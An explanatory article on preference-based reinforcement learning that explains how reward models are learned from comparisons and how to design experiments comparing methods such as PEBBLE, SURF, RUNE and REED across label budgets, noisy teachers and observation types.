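# Comparing reward-learning methods under different amounts of preference data, label noise and observation types

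## Learning a reward function from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Somebody normally has to write the reward function, which produces those numbers, but a task like cleaning a table has no obvious formula. Preference-based reinforcement learning instead learns the reward function from comparisons. A person, or a program standing in for one, picks the better of two short stretches of the agent's behaviour. A neural network learns a reward function from many such judgements, and the agent trains on the rewards that the network outputs.

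*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the approach its modern form. With about 700 judgements per task, its method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robots. But judgements take time and people make mistakes, so much of the later work tries to learn from fewer or less accurate judgements. This leaves the practical problem of how to tell which of two methods needs fewer judgements when each comes with evidence that it does.

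*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) reported that its method, also called SURF, reached about 100% success on a simulated robot-arm task after a few hundred judgements, compared with about 50% for an earlier method called PEBBLE. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) introduced RUNE, which raised PEBBLE's success rate from 0.8 to 1.0 on a task named Sweep Into with 10,000 judgements. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) tested all three methods on Sweep Into with the same number of judgements. PEBBLE scored 0.28, RUNE 0.29 and SURF 0.48.

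These numbers can all be correct, because Liang and colleagues measured how often the agent succeeded once training had settled, while Metcalf and colleagues measured the reward collected over all of training. Liang and colleagues also averaged only five runs, and PEBBLE's 0.8 had a standard deviation of 0.4, which is what four successes and one complete failure would give. Judging such results requires knowing what the methods do and how researchers score them.

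### From judgements to rewards

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, in these studies a neural network that takes an observation and outputs an action. The return is the sum of the rewards a policy collects over an episode, which is one complete attempt at the task. During training, the algorithms usually shrink later rewards by a factor such as 0.99 per step. A segment is a short stretch of behaviour, usually 25 to 50 time steps of states and actions. A comparison is a pair of segments with a label that marks one as better or both as equal. The data exclude pairs that the labeller cannot judge. The budget is the total number of comparisons a method may use in one run.

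The reward model is the network that learns from the comparisons. It takes a single state and action and gives a single number. The labels concern whole segments, so something has to connect the two, and nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. Write S(A) for the sum of the predicted rewards over segment A. The predicted probability that the labeller prefers A to B is then

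P(A over B) = exp(S(A)) / (exp(S(A)) + exp(S(B)))

Only the difference between the two sums matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels probable, by minimising the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[y(A) × log P(A over B) + y(B) × log P(B over A)]

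Here y(A) and y(B) are 1 and 0 if the labeller chose A, 0 and 1 if the labeller chose B, and one half each for a tie. Suppose the reward model currently gives these values to two three-step segments:

| Segment | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

The exponentials of the sums are 3.32 and 1.49, so the predicted probability that the labeller prefers A is 3.32 / 4.81, or 0.69. The loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37 if the labeller chooses A and −log 0.31 = 1.17 if the labeller chooses B. For a tie, the loss is the average of the two, 0.77.

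The slope of the loss determines how a label changes the predicted rewards. A label for A pushes each of A's three rewards up and each of B's down with a strength of 0.31, which is one minus the predicted probability that A is preferred. A label for B pushes them the opposite way with a strength of 0.69. If A really is better, a mistaken label therefore pushes the rewards more than twice as hard as a correct one. All three of A's rewards get the same push because a single label doesn't indicate which step made the segment better. The model can learn that only from many comparisons, as similar steps appear in winning and losing segments.

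The labels don't fully determine the reward function. For example, adding 1 to every predicted reward raises both sums by 3 and doesn't change the predicted preferences. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescale the learned rewards to have a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation, and later methods squash the network's output to between −1 and 1.

A more serious objection is to the assumption that people judge a segment by the reward inside it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe a task in which the agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. Two steps straight towards the goal and two wasted steps both add up to −2, so the formula predicts that people will choose each equally often, though most people would pick the steps towards the goal. They propose that people respond to regret, meaning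 how far a segment's actions fall short of the best available ones. Regret predicted the human preferences they collected in a grid-world task better than summed reward did. When a program produces the labels by adding up rewards, the assumption holds by construction, but the objection still matters for whether results from such a study carry over to human labellers.

### The online loop

Most of these methods collect comparisons while the agent is still learning. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, use a loop with these steps:

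1. Explore. The agent acts without any task reward and stores what happens in a memory called the replay buffer.
2. Select pairs. The program cuts segments from the buffer and pairs them up, either at random or by disagreement. For disagreement, several reward models (usually three, with different random starting weights) each predict the label for a large batch of candidate pairs, and the program keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most.
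3. Label. The labeller judges each pair, and the program adds the result to the set of comparisons.
4. Update the reward model. The program takes a number of training steps on the loss above, using the comparisons gathered so far.
5. Train the policy. The agent goes on acting, the reward model supplies a reward for every step, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm improves the policy.
6. Repeat from step 2 at fixed intervals until the budget runs out.

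With the B-Pref settings for Walker-walk, a task in which a simulated two-legged figure has to walk, PEBBLE has a labelling session every 20,000 time steps. Each session collects 200 comparisons if the total budget is 2,000, or 50 if it is 500, so both budgets last ten sessions.

The alternative is to gather all the comparisons first, fit the reward model to that fixed dataset, and only then train a policy, as Knox and colleagues do. Christiano and colleagues tried a version of this, taking every comparison from the start of training, and it did badly. As the policy improved, it reached situations unlike those in the early segments, where the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies repeated forever. This is evidence against relying on comparisons of an untrained policy's behaviour, but weaker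 evidence against using fixed datasets that already contain competent behaviour.

A fixed dataset is useful for comparing methods because every method can learn from identical labels. In the online loop, each method's own policy produces the segments, so two methods with the same budget learn from different comparisons. One method can then perform better because its policy gave the labeller more useful segments to compare.

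### PrefPPO, PEBBLE and their successors

PrefPPO is the 2017 method re-implemented by Lee and colleagues for their studies with a newer learning algorithm, PPO. PPO learns from the current policy's recent experience and then discards it. This works well with a reward model that keeps changing, because no outdated rewards are kept, but it requires a great deal of experience.

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) switched to soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains on samples from the replay buffer, so that it could reuse old experience. Each entry in the buffer carries the reward that the reward model gave it at the time. After a labelling session that reward may be wrong, and the policy would go on learning from a mixture of current and outdated rewards. *PEBBLE* therefore recomputes every stored reward each time the reward model changes.

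PEBBLE's other addition is a training phase of about 10,000 time steps before the first labels, in which the agent learns only to seek variety. Without this phase, the labeller would be comparing examples of an untrained agent moving aimlessly, which provides little information. The temporary reward for a state is the logarithm of its distance from its k-th nearest neighbour among the states in the buffer, so unfamiliar states receive higher rewards. By the first labelling session, the buffer holds a range of different movements.

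With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward in three locomotion tasks, while PrefPPO, with as many as 2,100, fell short of PPO trained on the true reward. On a four-legged walking task, relabelling alone gave a large improvement, and exploration added more. The main comparison somewhat favoured PEBBLE because PrefPPO lacked the exploration phase; adding it improved PrefPPO on two of the three tasks. The later B-Pref study by Lee and colleagues used the same exploration and pair selection for both methods, and PEBBLE still performed better in most environments.

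Four well-known methods build on PEBBLE and change different parts of its training loop. SURF adds to the reward model's training data by including unlabelled pairs that the model predicts with high confidence and by cropping segments to make new ones. RUNE gives the policy a bonus, which shrinks over training, for visiting states and actions where the reward models' predictions differ. *Meta-Reward-Net* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) also adjusts the reward model according to how well the agent's estimate of future return, trained on the learned rewards, reproduces the labels. REED (Metcalf and colleagues) trains the inner layers of the reward model to predict an encoding of the next state, using all the experience in the buffer, labelled or not.

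Metcalf and colleagues point out that these four ideas can be combined, but their experiments test each one separately on top of PEBBLE.

### Tasks with a hidden reward

Most of the evidence comes from two collections of simulated tasks. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) introduced a set of physics tasks, and preference studies mostly use the locomotion ones. Nearly every task gives a reward between 0 and 1 per time step, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so returns run from 0 to 1,000. The cheetah is a two-legged runner that moves in two dimensions. Its reward is its forward speed in metres per second divided by 10, limited to between 0 and 1. At a steady 6 metres per second, it earns 0.6 per step and a return of 600. The agent normally receives a list of numbers such as positions and velocities, but the suite can provide camera images of the same scene instead.

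Meta-World has 50 manipulation tasks for a single simulated robot arm, such as closing a door, opening a drawer and picking up an object. *Meta-World+* (2025), a revised version, keeps the same 50 tasks. Each task has a built-in reward, but researchers usually report the success rate. The original paper, *Meta-World* (2019), explains that reward values do not directly show how successful a policy is. An arm could, for example, collect a fair amount of reward near an object without ever moving it to the right place. Success usually means the object ends up within a set distance of its goal, such as 5 cm, according to *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (2024).

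That rule also has variants. *Chunking the Critic* (2025) counts an episode as a success only if the object is in place at the final time step, so an episode in which the arm reaches the goal and then knocks the object away counts as a failure. Some studies don't use success rates. Metcalf and colleagues score Meta-World by normalised return, which is the return of a policy trained on the learned reward divided by that of a policy trained on the true reward. This difference in metric accounts for part of the gap on Sweep Into.

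Both suites remain in regular use. *METTA* (2026) calls Meta-World a popular benchmark for agents that must adapt to new tasks. *V-Simba* (2026), a study of control from images, describes the DeepMind suite as standard but leaves out its easy tasks because they are no longer difficult enough.

These suites are useful here because every task already has a reward function. Researchers hide this ground-truth reward from the learner. During training, a program called a simulated teacher acts as the labeller. It adds up the ground-truth reward over each segment and picks the segment with the higher total. A teacher that always does this correctly is called an oracle, but researchers can also program the teacher to make mistakes. After training, they use the same reward function to score the policy.

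This saves a lot of labelling time. The contractors in the 2017 experiments took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. At 4 seconds each, one person would need about 11 hours to label 10,000 comparisons. For one row of results, covering a single task and budget, Metcalf and colleagues ran six methods ten times each. With 10,000 comparisons per run, the labelling would take about 670 hours.

Even when the reward is hidden from the agent, the environment can reveal information about it. Many simulated robot tasks end the episode when the robot falls over, and an agent can learn from this that falling is bad without any labels. Christiano and colleagues removed these early endings and, in the Atari games, also blacked out the on-screen score.

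A good score in this setup means a method has recovered the built-in reward, which may differ from what a person would want. In the PEBBLE experiments of Lee and colleagues, a walker reached the maximum score on the built-in reward while using only one leg. After 200 comparisons from a human trainer, the walker used both legs.

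## Choosing the question and the conditions to run

A comparison of reward-learning methods is made up of conditions, each of which combines one task, method, budget, simulated teacher and observation type. Observations are either state vectors or camera images (pixels). Researchers run each condition several times from different seeds, the random starting points of a run. Five tasks, six methods, five budgets, six teachers and two observation types make 1,800 conditions, or 18,000 runs with ten seeds each. Hardly anyone can run that many, so researchers have to choose conditions based on the claim they are testing.

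### What each claim requires

Whether one method is better than another on average depends on which conditions are averaged. Metcalf and colleagues tested two versions of REED. The Distillation version only has to predict an encoding of the next state that is similar to the actual one, while the Contrastive version also has to tell the actual next state from other states. In their main results, which use the oracle, Distillation REED has an average normalised return of 0.47 over ten conditions and plain PEBBLE has 0.46. On the six locomotion conditions alone, the averages are 0.80 and 0.52. On the four manipulation conditions, Distillation REED collapsed, meaning that the network learned to give every state the same encoding, which makes the prediction trivially easy. The overall 0.47 is roughly what one gets by counting those four conditions as zero, so it doesn't help someone choose a method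 for either a walking robot or a robot arm.

To show that a new method needs fewer labels than a baseline, a study has to compare the budgets at which the two reach the same score, so it has to run the baseline at larger budgets than the new method. *Preference VLM* (2025) tests PrefVLM, which reduces the need for human labels by using a vision-language model, a model that takes both images and text. PrefVLM ran with 1,000 human labels, and the baseline, PEBBLE, ran with 1,000 and 2,000. PrefVLM with 1,000 labels matched PEBBLE with 2,000. Running both methods only at 1,000 would have shown that PrefVLM scores higher for the same budget, but not how many labels it saves. The saving could still be larger or smaller at 100 or 10,000 labels.

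*SENIOR* (2025) proposes a new way to select pairs and guide exploration. It reports learning curves for six manipulation tasks but compares label budgets of 150, 250, 500 and 1,000 on only two of them. On one of these, Door Lock, its method reached nearly 100% success with 250 labels, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more. This is good evidence that the method saves labels on Door Lock, but little evidence that it does so on the four tasks outside the budget comparison.

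A claim that one method is "more robust to errors" than another is about how much each method loses, so both have to run with and without errors. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) tested a method called SARA on human-labelled comparisons after making 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels wrong. (The human labellers probably made mistakes too, so 0% means no added errors.) A statistical test over 24 combinations of task and condition found SARA better than every baseline. Because this test pools the conditions, it shows that SARA is better on average, but a method could pass it without being more robust if it were equally far ahead at every error rate. The evidence for robustness is that SARA's returns stayed stable up to 20% errors, while individual baselines lost up to 73% on some datasets.

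### Main effects and interactions

In statistics, a factor is something that an experiment varies, and a level is one of its values. The following invented experiment has two factors, the method and the share of wrong labels, with two levels each. The scores are normalised returns.

| | No wrong labels | 20% wrong labels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| New method | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
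| Average | 0.825 | 0.525 | |

The main effect of a factor is the difference between the average results at its levels. The main effect of the method is 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15, and the main effect of the errors is 0.525 − 0.825 = −0.30. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. The new method's advantage is 0.05 with correct labels and 0.25 with wrong ones, so the interaction is 0.20. The errors lower the old method's result by 0.40 and the new method's by 0.20, which gives the same interaction.

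Suppose the new method had instead scored 0.95 with correct labels and 0.55 with wrong ones. Its average would still be 0.75, but its score would drop by 0.40, as much as the old method's. It would be better on average but no more robust to wrong labels. Testing both methods only with wrong labels would not reveal this, because the new method would score higher whether or not it was more robust.

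The size of an interaction also depends on whether it is measured in differences or proportions. In the second version, both methods lose 0.40, but the old method keeps 50% of its score and the new one keeps 58%, so the new method looks slightly more robust when measured by proportion. It is best to choose the measure before seeing the results. Very low scores are also a problem because a method that scores 0.02 with correct labels can hardly score lower with wrong ones.

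When experimental conditions interact, a conclusion drawn under one can reverse under another. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested RIME, a method that looks for labels that clash with the reward model's predictions and filters out or flips them. They compared uniform noise, which is equally likely to flip any label, with errors concentrated on the pairs that the reward model considers closest. On cheetah-run, with 30% of labels wrong, RIME's return was 182 with the concentrated errors and 473 with uniform noise. On walker-walk, it was 498 with the concentrated errors and 363 with uniform noise. With only five runs per condition, the difference on walker-walk could be due to chance. But the effect of concentrating the errors differed by 427 points between the two tasks, more than three times the standard error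 of that difference, and a study that used only cheetah-run would have missed this.

Measuring an interaction takes four times as many seeds as measuring a main effect to the same precision. Suppose each of the four cells in the two-by-two table has a standard error of s. The main effect is the average of two cells minus the average of the other two, so its standard error is also s. The interaction adds two cells and subtracts the other two without averaging, so its standard error is 2s, and halving a standard error takes four times as many runs. REED's normalised returns often have a standard deviation of about 0.2. With ten seeds, s is about 0.06 and the interaction's standard error is about 0.13, so the experiment could easily miss the interaction of 0.20 in the table.

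### Full and partial grids

A full grid includes every combination of the chosen levels. The main results table of Li and colleagues is a full grid of nine kinds of noise, four error rates and three tasks, for a total of 108 conditions and 540 runs. It covers only RIME, with one budget per task and no error-free condition. Readers can compare the kinds of noise on each task, but they cannot tell how much worse RIME performs than it would with correct labels, or whether a larger budget would help.

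Changing one factor at a time from a reference condition takes fewer runs than testing every combination. Lee and colleagues designed the teachers in B-Pref this way. The reference is an oracle, and each of the other five teachers differs from it in one respect: one chooses at random, with better odds for the better segment; one flips 10% of its labels; one skips pairs in which neither segment is any good; one calls close pairs equal; and one gives more weight to the end of a segment. This design is meant to isolate the effect of each property, so that if a method does worse with the teacher that flips labels than with the oracle, the flipped labels must be responsible. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that none of these teachers may be an accurate model of a person. A real labeller might make careless mistakes and also give more weight to the end of a segment, and B-Pref's results can't show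 whether those two faults together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

B-Pref tests every combination of two methods (PEBBLE and PrefPPO), six teachers and four tasks (walker-walk, quadruped-walk, button press and sweep into). That makes 48 conditions before counting the different budgets, with ten runs per condition.

Lee and colleagues left pixel observations out of B-Pref to keep the problem of working out what is in an image separate from learning from preferences. With pixels, a low score could mean that a method handles wrong labels badly or that it can't find the robot's legs in the picture. They also left out sparse rewards, which come only at rare events such as finishing the task, because those make exploration harder. Leaving out pixels was sensible for a first benchmark, but it limits B-Pref's findings about wrong labels to state observations.

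A partial grid leaves out some combinations in a balanced way. B-Pref's five properties have 32 on-off combinations. The 16 teachers with an even number of changes from the oracle would be enough to estimate all five main effects and all ten pairwise interactions, provided that interactions among three or more properties are negligible. With fewer factors, this kind of saving is risky. Suppose someone runs these four of the eight combinations of two methods, two teachers and two observation types:

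| Method | Teacher | Observations | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | Oracle | Pixels | 0.6 |
| PEBBLE | Flips labels | State | 0.6 |
| REED | Oracle | State | 0.8 |
| REED | Flips labels | Pixels | 0.6 |

The design can't separate the effect of the method from the interaction between the teacher and the observations, even though every level appears twice. REED seems to be better by 0.1, but the same scores would result if REED made no difference and the score fell by 0.2 with wrong labels, with pixels, or with both together.

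### The REED grid and its gaps

Metcalf and colleagues took over B-Pref's six kinds of teacher and added cheetah-run, more budgets and pixel observations. They used ten seeds per condition. Their full results for PEBBLE and PrefPPO, each with and without REED, have this layout:

| Observations | Tasks | Budgets | Methods | Teachers | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Walker-walk, cheetah-run | 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000 | 6 | 6 | 360 |
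| State | Quadruped-walk | The same and 2,000 | 6 | 6 | 216 |
| State | Button press, sweep into | 2,500, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 | 4 | 6 | 192 |
| Pixels | Three locomotion tasks | 50, 100, 250, 500, 1,000 | 3 | 1 | 45 |
| Pixels | Six manipulation tasks | 2,500, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 | 3 | 1 | 72 |

There are 768 conditions with state observations and 117 with pixels. At ten runs per condition, that makes 7,680 state runs and 1,170 pixel runs. Each run lasts 500,000 time steps, or a million on quadruped-walk and sweep into, so the state runs alone total about 5.4 billion steps. These counts exclude SURF, RUNE, Meta-Reward-Net and the policies trained on the ground-truth reward.

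The results for the manipulation tasks with state observations cover only four methods because Distillation REED collapsed there. PrefPPO is missing from the pixel experiments because it had performed poorly with states. Leaving it out saved a lot of computing, but relies on the assumption that a method that does badly with states will also do badly with pixels. Distillation REED is a counterexample from the same paper, since it collapsed with states on the manipulation tasks but did not collapse with pixels.

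A larger gap is that every pixel condition uses the oracle. Using all six teachers would have turned the 117 pixel conditions into 702. Metcalf and colleagues write that REED improves performance across tasks, labelling strategies, budgets and observation types, and their averages broadly support this for each factor separately. But because they didn't test wrong labels with pixels, their results can't establish that REED outperforms PEBBLE when labels are wrong and observations are images, or that label errors reduce performance more with images than with state vectors.

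Only 52 combinations of task, method and budget have both state and pixel results, so there are also fewer direct comparisons between the two than you might expect from the totals. Four of the six manipulation tasks have only pixel results, and the locomotion tasks have a budget of 200 with states but 250 with pixels.

### Online collection or a fixed dataset

B-Pref and REED collect comparisons online, so they measure the whole method, including how it explores and which pairs it selects. If REED does better than PEBBLE, that shows REED produces better policies for the same number of labels, but not that its reward model learns more from each label.

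The labels can differ a lot even when the budget and the teacher are the same. Lee and colleagues ran PEBBLE on quadruped-walk with 2,000 comparisons and a teacher that labels close pairs as equal. Selecting pairs by the reward model's uncertainty produced more ties than other selection methods, yet led to higher returns. Such differences are a particular problem for studies of label errors, because if a teacher makes more mistakes on close pairs, a method that produces more of those pairs will have a higher error rate. Anyone running an online study should therefore record the actual share of wrong labels in each run.

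If every method uses the same dataset, a difference in the results must come from how the methods use the comparisons. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of feedback, including pairwise comparisons, ratings and demonstrations. They took segments from expert policies at different stages of training, fitted reward models to the resulting data and then trained new policies. They generated five datasets because the random choice of segments could affect the results, and running more seeds on a single dataset would not reveal this.

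An experiment on a fixed dataset can't measure the benefit of collecting better comparisons, which is the purpose of both PEBBLE's exploration phase and selecting pairs by disagreement. It may also have to exclude some methods. Rajaram and colleagues note that RIME, which requests labels while the policy trains, is not straightforward to adapt to a fixed dataset.

Some studies also train the policy on the fixed dataset, without new interaction with the environment. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that on many standard datasets, replacing every reward with zero or another constant led to policies about as good as those trained on the true reward, or better. They found that the reward did matter when the data were highly varied or came from several tasks. If the data already contain competent behaviour, a policy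 that stays close to them will do well whatever the reward. Such a study therefore needs a control policy trained on a constant reward. If the control does as well as the policies trained on learned rewards, the dataset is no use for comparing reward-learning methods.

### Cutting a grid that is too expensive

Suppose someone wants to know whether REED copes better than PEBBLE with wrong labels when both learn from pixels. Extending all 117 of REED's pixel conditions to the other five teachers would take 5,850 runs. A much smaller online experiment can test the claim:

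1. Write the claim as a subtraction. Here it is PEBBLE's loss from wrong labels minus REED's loss, both with pixels. To claim that this difference is larger with pixels than with states, one would have to run the same conditions with states too.
2. Keep every combination of the factors in the claim, but use only two levels of each. PEBBLE and Contrastive REED, each with the oracle and with a teacher that flips 10% of labels, make four conditions per task.
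3. Fix the other factors at levels where scores have room to fall. Cheetah-run is unsuitable because PEBBLE never scored above 0.03 on it with pixels. Quadruped-walk with 1,000 comparisons, where PEBBLE scored 0.47, and button press with 20,000, where it scored 0.33, are better choices. Two tasks make eight conditions.
4. Spend part of the saving on seeds. With a standard deviation of 0.2, forty seeds bring the standard error of the interaction down to about 0.06 on each task. Eight conditions then take 320 runs, about 5% of the original 5,850.
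5. Change the fixed factors one at a time as a check. Repeating the four conditions for one task with a smaller budget and ten seeds takes another 40 runs. They can reveal a large change in the interaction, but not a small one.
6. Decide before the main runs how to score a method that collapses, and list every omitted condition with the reason for leaving it out.

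## Varying the number of comparisons

The number of comparisons can change which of two methods does better. Metcalf and colleagues tested SURF and PEBBLE on cheetah-run with an oracle. With 50 comparisons, SURF had a normalised return of 0.55 and PEBBLE 0.35. With 500, PEBBLE reached 0.86, while SURF was almost unchanged at 0.56. Both gaps are about three times their standard error or more, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

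Other studies have covered narrower ranges. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, tested SDP, which first trains the reward model to give random behaviour the lowest possible reward. On walker-walk they used 60, 100 and 200 labels, which were numerical ratings of single segments rather than comparisons. SDP beat the same learner without this first stage at all three budgets. But the largest budget was only 3.3 times the smallest, and with only 60 ratings SDP did about as well as a policy trained on the true reward. Smaller budgets would have better shown how few ratings it needs.

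Starting with too many comparisons can also hide a real advantage. In the SENIOR study's Door Lock test, an experiment that started at several thousand comparisons might have found no difference between the methods.

### Choosing the budgets

The smallest budget should leave the baseline close to failure, and the largest should take it close to the point where more labels stop helping. Budgets in between are better spaced by equal ratios than by equal steps, because early labels usually help more than later ones. On walker-walk, PEBBLE's score rose from 0.21 with 50 comparisons to 0.52 with 200 and 0.85 with 1,000. Five equally spaced budgets would be 50, 288, 525, 763 and 1,000, so about half of the total rise would fall between the first two. With equal ratios, each budget is (1,000 / 50)^(1/4), or 2.11, times the one before. This gives 50, 106, 224, 473 and 1,000, which is close to the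 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 that Metcalf and colleagues used.

A run with no comparisons is a useful addition. PEBBLE scored 0.38 on quadruped-walk with both 50 and 100 comparisons. It may have learned a little from the labels both times or nothing at all, and only a run without labels could show which.

Locomotion studies tend to use 50 to 2,000 comparisons and manipulation studies 2,500 to 20,000 because those are roughly the ranges over which PEBBLE improves. On Meta-World's sweep into task, it scored only 0.15 with 2,500 comparisons and 0.53 with 20,000. One likely reason it needs so many is that Meta-World states are so similar. Metcalf and colleagues measured the cosine similarity of the stored state vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, and found an average of 0.9. If most segments look nearly the same, each label gives the reward model less information about what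 matters.

The ranges also come partly from earlier papers. Lee and colleagues used 500 to 2,000 comparisons for locomotion and 10,000 or 20,000 for manipulation in B-Pref, and Metcalf and colleagues added smaller numbers of comparisons. These ranges may not suit a new task or method. Door Lock needed only 250 comparisons with the SENIOR method. On Sweep Into, PEBBLE's score rose from 0.28 to 0.53 between 10,000 and 20,000 comparisons and was still climbing, so that range stops too early.

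When people provide the labels, their patience may limit the number of comparisons. Muslimani and Taylor ran a study with 16 people and chose two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, that an agent can learn from 40 and 48 comparisons respectively. Each participant labelled for two methods, and a session on one task still took 60 to 90 minutes.

### What changes along with the budget

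In the online loop, the budget is the number of labelling sessions multiplied by the number of comparisons in each, so changing it means changing at least one of these. Suppose training on walker-walk lasts 500,000 steps, with a session of 50 comparisons every 20,000 steps. A budget of 50 allows one session near the start, and a budget of 1,000 allows 20, the last at around step 400,000. The agent with 50 comparisons gets no feedback on anything it learns later, while the agent with 1,000 gets feedback for most of training but has only 100,000 steps left to train on its final reward model. Any difference between their scores reflects the timing of the labels as well as their number.

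Metcalf and colleagues avoided this by fixing the number of sessions. Their locomotion runs have ten sessions at budgets from 50 to 1,000 comparisons, or 5 to 100 per session, so labelling on walker-walk always stops about 200,000 steps in. Fixing the number of sessions is usually the better choice, although it affects which pairs the teacher sees. If the program ranks candidate pairs by disagreement, the top 5 will have more disagreement on average than the top 100.

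Multiplying out the settings before starting shows whether a run is long enough to use its whole budget. For a manipulation budget of 20,000 comparisons, Metcalf and colleagues list 100 comparisons per session and a session every 5,000 steps. Using the full budget therefore takes 200 sessions, or a million steps, which is the length of their runs on sweep into. But their button-press runs last only 500,000 steps, enough for about 100 sessions and 10,000 comparisons. If the listed settings are the ones they used, every button-press run ended with about half its budget unused. The ratios between the budgets would still be right, but the budgets would be about half as large as reported.

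#### Batch size and gradient steps

A reward model learns from comparisons in batches. Each gradient step adjusts the network once, using the slope of the loss averaged over one batch. Metcalf and colleagues set the batch size equal to the number of comparisons per session, so it fell from 100 to 5 as the budget fell from 1,000 to 50.

An average over 5 comparisons is about 4.5 (√20) times as noisy as an average over 100. Wrong labels make this worse. If a teacher gets 10% of labels wrong, 41% of batches of 5 contain at least one wrong label, which means at least 20% of the labels in those batches are wrong. In batches of 100, the share of wrong labels stays fairly close to 10%.

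Noisy steps can make a network learn badly, but they can also keep it from memorising a small dataset, so it is hard to predict whether smaller batches raise or lower the curve. Some of PEBBLE's drop from 0.85 to 0.21 on walker-walk could be due to the smaller batches rather than the lack of labels. Comparing two methods at the same budget is safer because they share a batch size. Even then, REED might be less affected by small batches, since it also trains most of the reward model on unlabelled experience, in batches whose size does not depend on the budget.

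Simply fixing the batch size creates a different problem. A pass means going through every comparison once. This invented example shows what happens to the number of passes and gradient steps under three rules:

| Rule | Budget | Batch size | Passes | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch equals session size | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 500 |
| Batch equals session size | 50 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Fixed batch and passes | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 1,000 |
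| Fixed batch and passes | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Fixed batch and steps | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Fixed batch and steps | 50 | 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When the number of comparisons changes, the batch size, number of passes over the data and number of gradient steps cannot all stay the same. If the batch size and number of passes are fixed, the model with 50 comparisons gets so few gradient steps that it may not finish learning. If the number of steps is fixed instead, it trains on each comparison 1,000 times and may memorise them.

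A reasonable solution is to fix the batch size, choose the number of steps for each budget in pilot runs, and then use those step counts for every method. If the pilot uses extra comparisons to decide when to stop, the study should report them. For a study that has already tied the batch size to the budget, one check that takes little compute is to rerun the largest budget with the smallest budget's batch size and the same number of steps. In the example, that means 500 steps on batches of 5, drawn from 1,000 comparisons instead of 50. If the score is still close to the original score for 1,000, small batches can't explain the drop.

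### Selecting pairs and scheduling sessions

The value of a budget also depends on which pairs the teacher labels. Lee and colleagues tested six selection rules with PEBBLE on quadruped-walk, using budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 comparisons. The rules were random selection, disagreement, entropy, coverage, and coverage combined with either disagreement or entropy. Entropy selects the pairs on which a single model is least certain. Coverage selects pairs whose states are unlike those already chosen, without using the model's predictions. Disagreement and entropy on their own gave the highest returns. Coverage did no better than random selection and took longer to compute.

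This was only one task, and a more recent study found that selecting uncertain pairs can do worse than selecting random ones. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) compared five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, including their own, PreferenceEKF. Each method chose 60 comparisons from a fixed pool in each of 12 tasks. With either disagreement or entropy as the selection rule, at least one of the five methods did worse than with random pairs. Only a third rule, information gain, matched or beat random selection for all five.

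Information gain measures how much a label is expected to reveal about which reward model is right. Suppose there are two reward models and two candidate pairs. On the first pair, both models give segment A a 50% chance of winning. On the second, one model gives it 95% and the other 5%. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, so its entropy is 1 bit. Information gain subtracts the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, which is 1 bit for the first pair and 0.29 for the second. The gain is therefore 0 for the first pair and 0.71 bits for the second. Both models are uncertain about the first pair, but a label for it can't favour either one because they make the same prediction.

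Zhou and Biyik scored the reward models by how well they predicted held-out labels. When they trained policies on the learned rewards, all the methods had similar returns, so the better predictions did not lead to noticeably better behaviour. PreferenceEKF normally starts from a small set of labelled comparisons that are not counted in the budget of 60, though it still works without them. A study of label efficiency should count these labels.

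How the comparisons are spread over time seems to matter less. Lee and colleagues tested three schedules in which an oracle labelled the same total number of comparisons. One kept every session the same size, one started with sessions twice as large and shrank them, and one started with sessions half as large and enlarged them. In most tasks, neither changing schedule was much better than the constant one. But these variations are fairly mild compared with collecting every comparison at the start, which worked badly for Christiano and colleagues.

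### Subsets of a fixed dataset

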